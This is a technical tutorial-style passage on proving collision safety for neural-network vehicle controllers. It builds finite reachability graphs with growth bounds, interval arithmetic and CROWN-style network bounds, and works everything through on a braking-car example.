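# Graph-based safety proofs for learned vehicle controllers under bounded uncertainty

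## The safety question for a vehicle steered by a learned controller

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, trained to turn measurements into steering, braking or throttle commands. Graph-based safety proofs are one way to establish that a vehicle under such a controller never collides. The method divides the possible situations into finitely many cells, draws an edge from one cell to another wherever the vehicle might move between them, and searches the graph for a route to a collision. If no route exists, the vehicle is safe, provided the assumptions behind the edges hold. The idea comes from hardware and software verification, where engineers prove a property by exploring every state a circuit or program can enter. Vehicles are harder to verify because their position and speed vary continuously and because wind, road surface and brakes affect them in ways nobody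 can predict exactly.

### A car and a stopped obstacle

A car approaching a stopped obstacle on a straight road illustrates most of the terms used here. The state at any moment consists of the gap *d* to the obstacle and the car's speed *v*. Once every control period Δ, the controller reads the state and returns an acceleration *a*, negative for braking, which the car holds until the controller runs again. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses an aircraft system with a control period of one second. The car example uses a tenth of a second.

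The car never delivers exactly the acceleration the controller asks for. A slope, a headwind or worn brake pads add an unknown amount *w*, the disturbance. Nobody knows its value, but an analyst may be willing to assume that it stays within some interval, and that interval is the disturbance bound. If *w* stays constant over one period and the car keeps moving, the state changes as follows:

d′ = d − vΔ − ½(a + w)Δ²

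v′ = v + (a + w)Δ

The unsafe set contains every state with d ≤ 0. The closed loop is the controller and the car's motion taken together: the state fixes the command, the command changes the state, and the new state fixes the next command. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the general version in one line:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E }

Here *u* is the network, *F* describes how the vehicle moves without commands, *B* translates commands into motion, δ is the time step and *E* is the set of admissible disturbances. The result is a set because a state has one possible successor for each disturbance in *E*.

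### Why checking the commands does not settle the matter

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its strongest braking command is 8 m/s², and the disturbance bound is plus or minus 1 m/s². In the worst case the brakes deliver 7 m/s², and the car needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 28.6 metres, to stop. A gap of 30 metres is therefore enough. If the controller commands no braking for a single control period, the gap shrinks to 28 metres, with no immediate sign of a problem. But if the brakes then deliver only 7 m/s², the car will collide even under full braking, about 2.5 seconds (25 control periods) after the mistake.

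These states form the losing set, from which no available action can prevent an eventual collision when the disturbance takes its worst values. For this car, the set contains every state with d ≤ v²/14. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use a similar set in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* for a car following another at constant speed. A curve in the plane of gap and relative speed separates states where braking can still prevent a collision from those where it cannot. They also point out that a filter that blocks only commands whose next state is a collision acts too late, since the command that made the collision unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

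Much of the research on neural network verification checks only whether the network's output is acceptable for every input in some region. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which a set of neural networks replaces a very large table of turn advisories. One property researchers check is that the network commands a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran object that a network can satisfy such properties and still be unsafe, because they don't account for how the aircraft responds to the turn or for the network running again a second later, when it may change its advice.

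In the car example too, a controller can obey a rule about its outputs and still crash. Suppose the rule is "at 20 m/s, brake fully whenever the gap is below 29 metres". The controller in the example coasts at 30 metres, which the rule allows, and brakes fully at 28, but it can still hit the obstacle. A threshold of 31 metres would be adequate at that speed, but finding it requires combining the stopping distance, the control period and the disturbance bound, which amounts to doing the closed-loop analysis. Checking the network in isolation remains popular partly because it is tractable. Verifiers for this task run on graphics processors and scale to large networks, whereas Akinwande and colleagues report that the best closed-loop tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications.

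### What simulation leaves open

Simulation does treat the whole loop. An engineer picks a starting state, draws random disturbances, runs the controller against the model, and repeats. But random runs can miss rare behavior. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a small example with three continuous variables, four modes of motion and a disturbance between −0.25 and 0.25. Only six of 5,000 random runs reached one particular mode. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 500 runs would have had a better than even chance of never seeing it. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

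If *n* independent test runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. But that probability applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the starting states and disturbances. A disturbance bound assigns no probabilities, so a proof has to cover every sequence of gusts within the bound, including one that the sampler would produce once in a billion runs.

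Road testing has the same weakness and costs far more. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate by the research institute RAND that acceptable assurance would take tens of billions of test miles, and they add that repeated miles on quiet highways are worth little. They judge that neither road tests nor simulated ones can cover every possible driving scenario, even for a system whose maker restricts it to a small range of roads and conditions.

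Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling blindly, for instance by adjusting the disturbances to bring the car closer to the obstacle. This method is called falsification, and industry has adopted it more readily than proof. Any failure it finds proves that the controller can fail, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding none does not guarantee correctness.

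### Reachable sets, over-approximation and soundness

To cover all runs at once, an analyst tracks sets of states instead of single states. Let X₀ be the set of states in which the vehicle may start, and let Post(S) be the set of states the closed loop can reach one control period after a state in S, under some disturbance within the bound. The reachable set is the union of X₀, Post(X₀), Post(Post(X₀)) and so on, together with the states the vehicle passes through between controller updates. The system is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes this computation as a generalisation of numerical simulation from points to sets.

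Suppose the car starts with a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a speed of 19 to 20 m/s, and the controller commands zero acceleration for one period. Afterwards, the speed is between 18.9 and 20.1 m/s and the gap is between about 38.0 and 39.1 metres. These two intervals form a box that is slightly too large. It includes a car at 20.1 m/s with a gap of 39.1 metres, which cannot occur because the fastest cars also travel farthest during the period. The box is an over-approximation, a set that contains every state that can occur and possibly others.

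Analysts accept the surplus states because the exact set is generally intractable to compute, even for one step, when the motion is nonlinear and a neural network is in the loop. Instead, they usually compute a set X̂ₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(Xₜ), in the notation of *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), where *g* is one step of the closed loop, and then iterate. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its assumptions hold. Surplus states can still cause false alarms, and they accumulate because each step starts from the enlarged set of the previous one. In a graph, they appear as extra edges, which can form a spurious path, a route to a collision that no real trajectory follows.

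The iteration ends either at a chosen horizon, such as 200 control periods, or at a fixed point, where another step adds no new states. The result holds for all later time if the iteration reaches a fixed point. Otherwise, it covers only the periods up to the horizon.

### Why a failed proof does not show danger

A vehicle whose controller switches commands every period is a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with discrete changes. The standard model, the hybrid automaton, has a finite number of modes, each with its own law of motion, and rules for jumping between them. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether an unsafe state is reachable. The proof encodes a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation, as a hybrid automaton. An algorithm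 for reachability could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

The safety question is undecidable even for a system with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate one or stands still. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point to earlier results showing that nonlinear motion without any switching also makes it undecidable. In one of the largest decidable classes, every variable must take a new value, independent of its old one, whenever its law of motion changes. Vehicles fall outside this class because a car's speed carries over when the controller switches from coasting to braking.

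The theorem rules out a method that decides reachability for every system in the general class, but some individual systems can still be solved. The losing set of the braking car above, for example, has a one-line formula. If a sound method that always finishes could also certify every safe system, its answers would decide reachability, which is impossible. Every sound method that always finishes therefore fails to prove that some safe systems are safe, and over-approximation increases the number of these failures.

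Kresse and colleagues used a simulated car called Car2D as one of their benchmarks. The original controller behaved safely in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachability analysis could not certify it and identified a possible violation after three time steps. The sampling may have missed a rare failure, or the over-approximation may have been too coarse, and they do not say which. Proving the controller unsafe would require a concrete trajectory that starts in the initial set, respects the bounds and ends in a collision.

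### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is a checked proof that the closed loop avoids the unsafe set under stated assumptions. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) gives the general form of this claim, including sensor error. The controller acts on an estimate *x* + *e*, where *e* is the sensor error, and the claim covers every disturbance signal and every error signal within their bounds, at every moment up to the horizon. Graph-based certificates are conditional in the same way. They prove that the vehicle will not collide if the motion model is right, the disturbance and sensor error stay within their bounds, and the vehicle starts in the initial set.

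A safety certificate applies only when all its conditions hold. If the disturbance is assumed to be at most 0.5 m/s² instead of 1, the car's worst stopping distance from 20 m/s falls to 26.7 metres, and a controller that starts braking at 28 metres can be certified. But on a wet road that reduces braking by a full 1 m/s², the same car can hit the obstacle. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't apply there because the disturbance exceeds the assumed bound. Sensor error can cause the same problem. If the sensor overestimates distance by two metres, a controller that starts braking at a measured 30 metres actually starts at 28. Lin and colleagues observe that one can always choose an error bound large enough to contain every error met in use, but that this makes the analysis more conservative, and it may then certify nothing.

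Bak and Tran openly list their assumptions, which favor the controller. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the protected aircraft also keeps its speed and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, the sensors are free of noise, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. A safety proof under these assumptions would be little evidence of safety in wind or with a slow pilot. A collision under them is much stronger evidence of danger, because a system that fails in ideal conditions cannot be presumed safe in worse ones.

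### Other routes, and how the field got here

The main alternatives to graph-based methods are set propagation and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Set propagation replaces the fixed grid with boxes, polytopes or polynomial enclosures of states and propagates them forward through the controller and the motion model. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game and computes a value function, whose sign at each state shows whether the vehicle can still avoid the unsafe set under the worst disturbance.

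The formal study of hybrid systems began in the early 1990s, when computer scientists and control engineers took up the subject from their separate fields. Timed automata, which add clocks to finite-state machines, came first. Henzinger's central observation in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* is that the uncountable state space of some classes of hybrid automata can be divided into finitely many groups of equivalent states, so methods for finite systems apply without loss. Most vehicles can't be divided exactly in this way, so researchers turned to finite abstractions that over-approximate the motion.

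In the late 2010s, researchers began verifying control loops that contain neural networks. According to the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, early work in 2018 bounded a network's outputs by a box and passed the box to existing reachability tools, but errors grew quickly. In 2019, a tool named Verisig rewrote certain networks as hybrid systems, and another, Sherlock, replaced the network with a polynomial approximation plus an error bound. Most work since then has focused on set propagation and Hamilton-Jacobi methods. Manganaris and colleagues are skeptical of discrete abstractions, which they consider unrealistic for most environments and prone to combinatorial explosion.

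Kresse and colleagues are more optimistic about controllers that themselves give a single command per cell. The verifier then doesn't have to bound a network's behaviour over a continuous region, so closed-loop analysis scales much better. The two assessments are compatible, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever the controller. A car and an obstacle need two variables, and a pair of aircraft at the same altitude needs about five.

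## Turning continuous motion into a finite graph

To build the graph for a braking car, an analyst picks the range of gaps and speeds to study, such as 0 to 100 m and 0 to 30 m/s, and divides it into cells of 1 m by 1 m/s. The resulting 3,000 cells are the graph's nodes. The edges connect each cell to the cells the car might occupy one control period later, and they take more work to construct. A missing edge can hide a route to a collision, while an extra edge can only cause a false alarm.

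A sound method draws a cell's edges from an over-approximation of its successors. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes a method that instead simulates from sampled starting points in the cell and draws only the edges those samples reveal. Every edge then matches a real movement, but the samples may miss a trajectory, so the theorem that guaranteed a correct controller no longer applies.

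### One cell under one command

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) developed a widely used construction in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. They intended it for designing controllers, but it works equally well for checking existing ones. It handles one cell and one command at a time.

1. Find the cell's centre *c* and its half-widths *r*, one for each state variable.
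2. Simulate the vehicle from *c* for one period τ under the command *u*, with no disturbance. Call the end point φ.
3. Compute r′ = β(r, u), which limits how far from φ any other trajectory from the cell can end.
4. Draw an edge to every cell that touches the box φ ± r′.

If the controller can issue several commands from the same cell, the analyst repeats the steps for each of them.

The function β is the growth bound. Reissig and colleagues assume that the vehicle moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u) plus a disturbance, and that the disturbance on variable *i* stays between −wᵢ and wᵢ, however quickly it varies in between. Under these assumptions, they prove that the following formula is a valid growth bound:

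β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds

Here *w* lists the largest possible disturbance for each variable, whereas in the car's equations of motion it was the disturbance at a given moment. L(u) is a square matrix that describes how strongly a difference in one variable drives a difference in another. The matrix exponential e^{L(u)τ} compounds this effect over the period. The first term is therefore the cell's initial spread after the motion has stretched it. The integral is the spread that the disturbance adds. The effect of a disturbance that arrives *s* seconds before the end of the period grows for *s* seconds.

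Errors in carrying out a command also enter through *w*. In one example from Reissig and colleagues, a DC-9 airliner is landing, and its thrust may be off by up to 5,000 newtons and its angle of attack by up to a quarter of a degree. They bound how strongly these errors affect the motion and obtain a *w* of 0.108 m/s² for speed, 0.002 radians per second for flight path angle and zero for altitude. If a disturbance interval is not centred on zero, for example because worn brakes can only be weaker than expected, the analyst can move its midpoint into *f* and use half its width as *w*.

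The analyst obtains L by differentiating *f*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* must be at least the rate at which fᵢ changes with variable *j*. Off the diagonal, the absolute value of this rate is used, because the difference in variable *j* may be positive or negative. On the diagonal, the rate keeps its sign, so the bound can shrink as well as grow. For example, air drag slows the faster of two cars more than the slower one, so their speeds draw together and the diagonal entry for speed is negative.

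These inequalities must hold at every state the vehicle might pass through during the period, and some of those states may lie well outside the starting cell. The analyst therefore needs a rough enclosure of the motion before computing the precise one. Standard methods supply the rough enclosure, and interval arithmetic can then bound the derivatives automatically. All of this requires a model of the vehicle. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) identifies the model as the main requirement, since a growth bound usually comes from bounds on the partial derivatives of the motion law.

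### The braking car, one step ahead

One cell covers gaps from 20 to 21 m and speeds from 10 to 11 m/s. The controller commands braking at 6 m/s², and the brakes deliver a deceleration *b* between 5 and 7 m/s². This example uses a control period of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s to make the changes easier to see.

The car is simple enough to work out directly with intervals. In half a second the speed falls by 2.5 to 3.5 m/s. The slowest car with the strongest braking ends at 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 m/s, and the fastest car with the weakest braking ends at 11 − 2.5 = 8.5 m/s. The new gap is

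d′ = d − 0.5v + 0.125b

Its smallest value is 20 − 5.5 + 0.625 = 15.125 m, and its largest is 21 − 5 + 0.875 = 16.875 m.

The growth bound gives the same box by another route. The centre of the cell is a gap of 20.5 m and a speed of 10.5 m/s. Without disturbance, the car at the centre ends at exactly 16 m and 7.5 m/s. The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −6, so the only partial derivative that isn't zero is that of the gap's rate with respect to speed, which is −1. L therefore has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, in the gap row and the speed column. The disturbance acts only on the speed, so *w* is 0 for the gap and 1 m/s² for the speed. For a matrix this simple, the exponential reduces to e^{Lτ} = I + Lτ, where I is the identity matrix, and the formula gives

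gap: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5² × 1 = 0.875 m

speed: 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 m/s

The box is 16 ± 0.875 m by 7.5 ± 1 m/s, as before. Of the 0.875 m uncertainty in the gap, 0.5 m comes from the cell's width, 0.25 m from the range of starting speeds and 0.125 m from the brakes.

On the 1 m by 1 m/s grid, the box touches two columns of cells (gaps of 15 to 16 and 16 to 17 m) and three rows (speeds of 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9 m/s), so the starting cell has six outgoing edges for this command. Reissig and colleagues use cells that include their boundaries, so the box only has to touch a cell to create an edge. With perfect brakes, the final speed would range from exactly 7 to exactly 8 m/s, but the starting cell would still have six edges because the box would touch the rows above and below.

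No real car can reach two corners of the box. To end with a gap of 16.875 m, a car must start at 10 m/s and brake at 7 m/s² throughout, so it ends at 6.5 m/s and cannot be travelling at 8.5 m/s. Likewise, a car that ends with a gap of 15.125 m always ends at 8.5 m/s, never at 6.5 m/s. If the brake error stays constant during the step, the reachable states form a hexagon that fills about 64 per cent of the box.

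*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) calls this kind of overestimation the wrapping effect. It adds no spurious edges in the car's first step, since a real car can reach each of the six cells. On a finer grid, it would add a spurious edge to a cell with gaps from 16.5 to 17 m and speeds from 8 to 8.5 m/s. That cell overlaps the box, but a car that ends at 8 m/s or faster has a gap of at most 16.375 m. To reduce the overestimation without changing the grid, Reissig and colleagues suggest covering the starting cell with smaller boxes, computing the successors of each one, and keeping only the edges that at least one of them produces.

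### Why no real successor escapes

The graph is sound because the growth bound limits how far a real, disturbed trajectory from anywhere in a cell can move, within one period, from the undisturbed trajectory that starts at the centre. Let ρ(t) be a list of half-widths that starts at *r* and grows according to dρ/dt = Lρ + w. The growth bound is the value of ρ after one period, and *PIRK* (2020), a software tool for systems with many variables, computes boxes by integrating this equation directly. The two trajectories start at most *r* apart in each variable. Consider the first time their difference in one variable reaches the corresponding entry of ρ. The differences in the other variables are still within their limits, so this difference can grow no faster than Lρ + w, the rate at which ρ itself grows, and therefore cannot exceed ρ. The full proof adds a small margin to *w* and lets it shrink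 to zero, which covers the case where the two rates are equal.

Every real successor therefore lies in the box. If the cells cover the whole state space, it also lies in some cell. That cell touches the box, so the graph contains an edge to it. Any other method of computing the box also works if the box encloses every successor. *CSymPlan* (2026), a planning method for robot arms with many joints, also requires the successors in the graph to include the cell of every state that the disturbed arm can reach.

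### Other ways to compute the box

The choice of method affects how many edges the graph has. For the braking car, the main alternatives give these results:

| Method | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bound | 15.125 to 16.875 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 6 |
| Interval arithmetic, gap computed from the old speed | 15.125 to 16.875 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 6 |
| Interval arithmetic, gap computed from the new speed | 14.875 to 17.125 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 12 |
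| A single Lipschitz constant | 14.75 to 17.25 | 6.25 to 8.75 | 12 |
| Mixed monotonicity | 15.125 to 16.875 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 6 |

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a formula with an interval and every operation with one on intervals. It is simple and sound, but the result depends on how the analyst writes the formula. The earlier formula for the new gap can also be written as d − 0.5v′ − 0.125b, where v′ is the new speed. But v′ already depends on *b*, and interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, so it combines the highest new speed with the strongest braking, which doubles the number of edges. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a minimal example of this dependency problem: if *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval subtraction puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

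Kresse and colleagues compute their successor boxes with interval arithmetic on a graphics processor. Rounding errors could make a box slightly too small, so their program either over-approximates each error or checks that the result is exact. The motion in their cruise-control benchmark has no disturbance term, so the spread in their boxes comes only from the starting states. They sometimes cut each successor box along the cell boundaries and carry the pieces forward, which keeps the enclosure tighter than rounding up to whole cells. For the braking car, the box covers an area of 3.5 (in metres times metres per second), whereas the six cells cover 6.

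A Lipschitz constant limits how much one step can magnify the distance between two states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) multiplies this constant by the size of the cell to get one radius for all variables. If distance means the larger of the differences in gap and speed, the car's constant is 1.5, because half of any speed difference adds to the gap difference. The half-width of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and the disturbance adds up to 0.5, the larger of its effects on gap and speed. The resulting radius of 1.25 is larger than necessary for both variables, because the initial spread in speed does not grow and the brakes add only 0.125 m to the spread in gap. The method also mixes metres with metres per second, so a change of units changes the box.

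A growth bound avoids this by treating each variable separately, and it can also depend on the command. Both features mattered in a test by Reissig and colleagues, in which a simulated vehicle had to patrol between two places in a maze without touching the walls. The vehicle's heading error feeds into its position error at a rate proportional to the wheel speed, so slow commands cause little spread. When they replaced L(u) with its largest value over all commands, the number of edges rose by only 16 per cent, from 37,266,181 to 43,288,873, but they could no longer show that any controller would do the job. A modest increase in edges can make a solvable problem unsolvable if the extra edges lead into walls.

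Mixed monotonicity follows the lower and upper limits of each variable instead of a centre and a spread. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) doubles the number of variables so that each limit moves at the worst rate the other limits allow. For the car, the lower limit of the gap shrinks at the upper limit of the speed, and the upper limit of the gap at the lower limit of the speed. The lower limit of the speed falls at 7 m/s² and the upper limit at 5 m/s². A single half-second simulation of these four numbers gives the box. The paper proves that this works for every Lipschitz continuous motion law and constructs the version that gives the tightest boxes the method can deliver. But this construction requires a minimum or maximum of *f* at every point of the simulation, which is trivial for the car but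 can take a lot of computation for a vehicle with complicated dynamics.

The car is an especially easy case. If an approaching car has negative velocity, as in the cruise-control model of Kresse and colleagues, then a larger initial gap, a larger initial velocity and harder braking all increase both the final gap and the final velocity. Such a system is monotone, and two extreme trajectories give the tightest possible box because a real car can reach the two corners where they end. For mixed-monotone systems in general, the boxes are usually larger than necessary, according to *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020).

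### States outside the grid

A vehicle can leave the range of states that the grid covers. A car at 29.5 m/s that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second ends above 30 m/s, where the example grid has no rectangles. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) add a cell named Out for everything beyond the grid. In the basic version of their method, a cell has an edge to Out whenever its successor box is not entirely inside the grid. Reissig and colleagues instead use several unbounded cells, such as one for all speeds above the limit. These overflow cells have no outgoing edges, because the analysis does not follow the vehicle beyond the grid. A safety check must therefore treat an overflow cell as unsafe unless the analyst has a separate reason to believe its states are harmless.

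Overflow cells can also expose a fault in the model. Suppose a car is moving at 0 to 1 m/s while the controller still commands braking at 6 m/s². According to the equations, the car ends the period moving in reverse, at between −3.5 and −1.5 m/s, which is outside the grid. A real car would have stopped. If the overflow cell counts as unsafe, the check raises a false alarm about a car at rest. The remedy is to hold the speed at zero once the car has stopped. This puts a kink in the motion law, and the formula for β assumes a smooth one, so the analyst needs another sound bound for the lowest row of cells. The short stopping distance provides one, since even the weakest braking stops a car moving at 1 m/s within 10 centimetres.

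The cells inside the grid must leave no gaps. Suppose an engineer removes the cells for speeds between 6 and 7 m/s because the car rarely drives at those speeds. The starting cell in the example then has four edges instead of six. A car that ends the step at 6.8 m/s has no node in the graph, so the search would miss any collision that follows. Overlaps are harmless, and Reissig and colleagues use them to account for sensor error by enlarging each cell to include every state that the sensor might place in it. Headings need no overflow cell because a full turn brings the vehicle back to the same direction, so their cells can form a closed ring.

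The number of edges grows quickly with the number of cells and commands. For the vehicle in the maze, Reissig and colleagues used about 91,000 bounded cells and 49 commands, and a desktop processor computed the 37 million edges in 2.25 seconds. The landing DC-9 also has three state variables, but its finer grid of 9.3 million cells and its 20 commands produced about 9.4 billion edges, which took 674 seconds to compute. Checking a fixed controller requires only the edges for commands it can issue.

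The successors of a cell form a rectangular block, so a program can store the block's centre and half-widths instead of each edge. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, trained a neural network to return these numbers for any cell and command. The network makes mistakes, so they measured its largest error over every combination of cell and command and added that error to the half-widths. The enlarged blocks contain every original edge, which keeps the method sound. Across their benchmarks, the method reduced the memory needed to design a controller by an average factor of about 131,000.

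## Bounding what the controller can command from a cell

To draw a cell's edges, an analyst must first know every command the controller can issue from that cell. A cell contains infinitely many states, and a neural network may respond differently to each. Testing a sample of states can therefore miss a command and the edge it would produce.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared sampling with exact methods on the mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their network scores three commands (push left, coast, push right), and the car executes the highest-scoring one. They divided the state space into 341,523 cells and sampled 100 random states in each, which yielded 344,126 pairs of a cell and a command the network could choose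 there. The verifier ReluVal found 344,127, so sampling had missed one command in one cell. Sampling took 173 seconds and ReluVal took 73. Another verifier, Reluplex, took about 16 hours and reported three further pairs, which came from states just outside the cell boundaries.

For each cell and command, such a verifier either finds a state in the cell where that command has the highest score or proves that none exists. The totals also show that at most 2,604 of the cells allow more than one command. Uncertainty about the controller's choice therefore adds few edges when it chooses from a short list.

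### Intervals through a small network

If the network's output is continuous, such as a braking level, the analyst needs an upper and a lower limit for each cell. Suppose the braking car has a network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2v − d)

h₂ = ReLU(2v − d + 8)

u = h₂ − h₁

The function ReLU(z) returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output *u* is the commanded deceleration in m/s². This network commands a deceleration of 2v − d + 8, but never less than 0 or more than 8, which is full braking. In the cell with gaps of 20 to 21 m and speeds of 10 to 11 m/s, 2v − d + 8 ranges from 7 to 10, so the actual commands range from 7 to 8.

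Interval bound propagation pushes intervals through the network one layer at a time:

1. The input of the first neuron lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
2. The input of the second neuron lies between 7 and 10, so h₂ lies between 7 and 10.
3. The output lies between 7 − 2 = 5 and 10 − 0 = 10.

The result is sound but five times too wide, and it includes commands above full braking. This is the dependency problem again, because both neurons depend on 2v − d and rise and fall together, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

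### Formulas instead of numbers

Symbolic methods such as ReluVal keep each neuron's value as a formula in the network's inputs for as long as possible. The second neuron's input is positive throughout the cell, so h₂ is exactly 2v − d + 8. The first neuron's input can be negative or positive, so no single linear formula describes its output.

The CROWN family of verifiers encloses such a neuron between two straight lines. If its input z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number m, then

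αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − ℓ)/(m − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. For h₁, ℓ is −1 and m is 2, so the upper line is ⅔(z + 1). Writing *s* for 2v − d and substituting the lines into the output formula gives

u ≥ (s + 8) − ⅔(s + 1) = s/3 + 22/3 ≥ 7

u ≤ (s + 8) − αs = 8 + (1 − α)s

With α = 1, the upper limit is 8, and the bounds match the true range. With α = 0, it is 10, no better than the interval result. Every α gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. In a larger network, each neuron whose input changes sign leaves some slack, so the bounds are rarely exact.

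*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes how this works for networks of any depth. The verifier works backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

### Splitting the cell

Interval propagation gives tighter bounds on smaller pieces of a cell. Halving the cell in both gap and speed gives four pieces with a combined range of 6.5 to 9.5. Halving again gives 16 pieces with a combined range of 7 to 8.75. The table shows how many edges the original cell has in each case, assuming a control period of half a second and a braking error of up to 1 m/s² in either direction.

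| Method | Commanded braking (m/s²) | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, whole cell | 5 to 10 | 24 |
| Intervals, 4 pieces | 6.5 to 9.5 | 15 |
| Intervals, 16 pieces | 7 to 8.75 | 12 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 7 to 10 | 15 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 7 to 8 | 12 |

These edge counts come from treating the range of commands as extra uncertainty in the braking. In the last row, the middle command is 7.5 and the true one differs from it by at most 0.5, so the disturbance bound on the speed rises from 1 to 1.5 m/s².

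Splitting also helps because neurons stop changing sign within a piece. In the two pieces with speeds above 10.5 m/s, 2v − d is never negative. Both neurons then have exact formulas, which cancel to give a command of exactly 8, whereas interval bounds still give 6.5 to 9.5.

The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial recommends splitting the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound. In the bound s/3 + 22/3, the coefficients are 2/3 for speed and −1/3 for the gap. Both sides of the cell have length 1, so the verifier splits speed first.

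Alpha-beta-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample first. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole region, and if those are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. Older approaches, which hand the network to a general-purpose logic or optimisation solver, scale worse because they make little use of such hardware. The verifier can still run out of time before it proves or refutes a property, in which case whoever builds the graph must assume the command is possible and draw its edges.

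### Bounding the whole step at once

Julian and Kochenderfer bound the network and the motion separately, so their method works with any network verifier and any motion model. They assume that the network can give any command in the cell's range at any state in the cell. In the braking example, this allows a car at 11 m/s to brake at only 7 m/s², although the network always commands 8 m/s² at that speed.

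Alpha-beta-CROWN also handles multiplication, division and trigonometric functions, so it can bound the network and the equations of motion as one function. For the example cell, linear bounds on the whole step reduce the upper bound on the new speed from 8 to 7.67 m/s. The successor box then no longer touches the cells for 8 to 9 m/s, so the number of edges falls from 12 to 9.

### Running the network once per cell

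A quantised controller avoids the bounding problem by rounding its input to a grid value, such as the centre of the cell, before the network runs. Every state in a cell then produces the same command, which the analyst can find by running the network once. At the centre of the example cell (20.5 m, 10.5 m/s), the network commands 8 m/s², and this command gives 9 edges.

Rounding can change how hard the car brakes. At a gap of 21 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the original network brakes at 7 m/s² and the quantised one at 8 m/s². A certificate for the quantised controller doesn't cover the original, so the vehicle has to use the same rounding.

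In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) train the network with the rounding already in place. They add a layer before the first hidden layer that replaces each state variable with the limits of the interval containing it. With two state variables, the first hidden layer therefore receives four numbers. The weights leading into the added layer stay fixed, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms train the rest. Their verification tool, BBReach, only needs to query the finished network, so the network's size, architecture and activation functions don't matter.

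One of the paper's examples shows how much error the network can cause without the extra layer. The example applies Polar, a tool that replaces a network with a polynomial and an error interval, to a system with two state variables. The error interval for the network was ±0.98 by the third step and ±4.47 by the fourth, while the intervals for the motion were only ±0.17 and ±0.46. Across the paper's benchmarks, controllers with the extra layer performed about as well as ordinary ones, and BBReach computed tighter reachable sets in less time than tools that approximate the network.

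In a method that propagates boxes, a box may straddle several of the controller's cells after one step. The verifier must then follow each part under its own command. BBReach limits the number of parts by merging neighbours, for example by replacing the intervals 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 with 0 to 2. A graph avoids this splitting if its cells are the same as the controller's.

### The network's error as a disturbance

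Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a slower controller that they know to be safe. If they can bound the difference between the two, they can treat that difference as another disturbance and don't have to analyse the network cell by cell.

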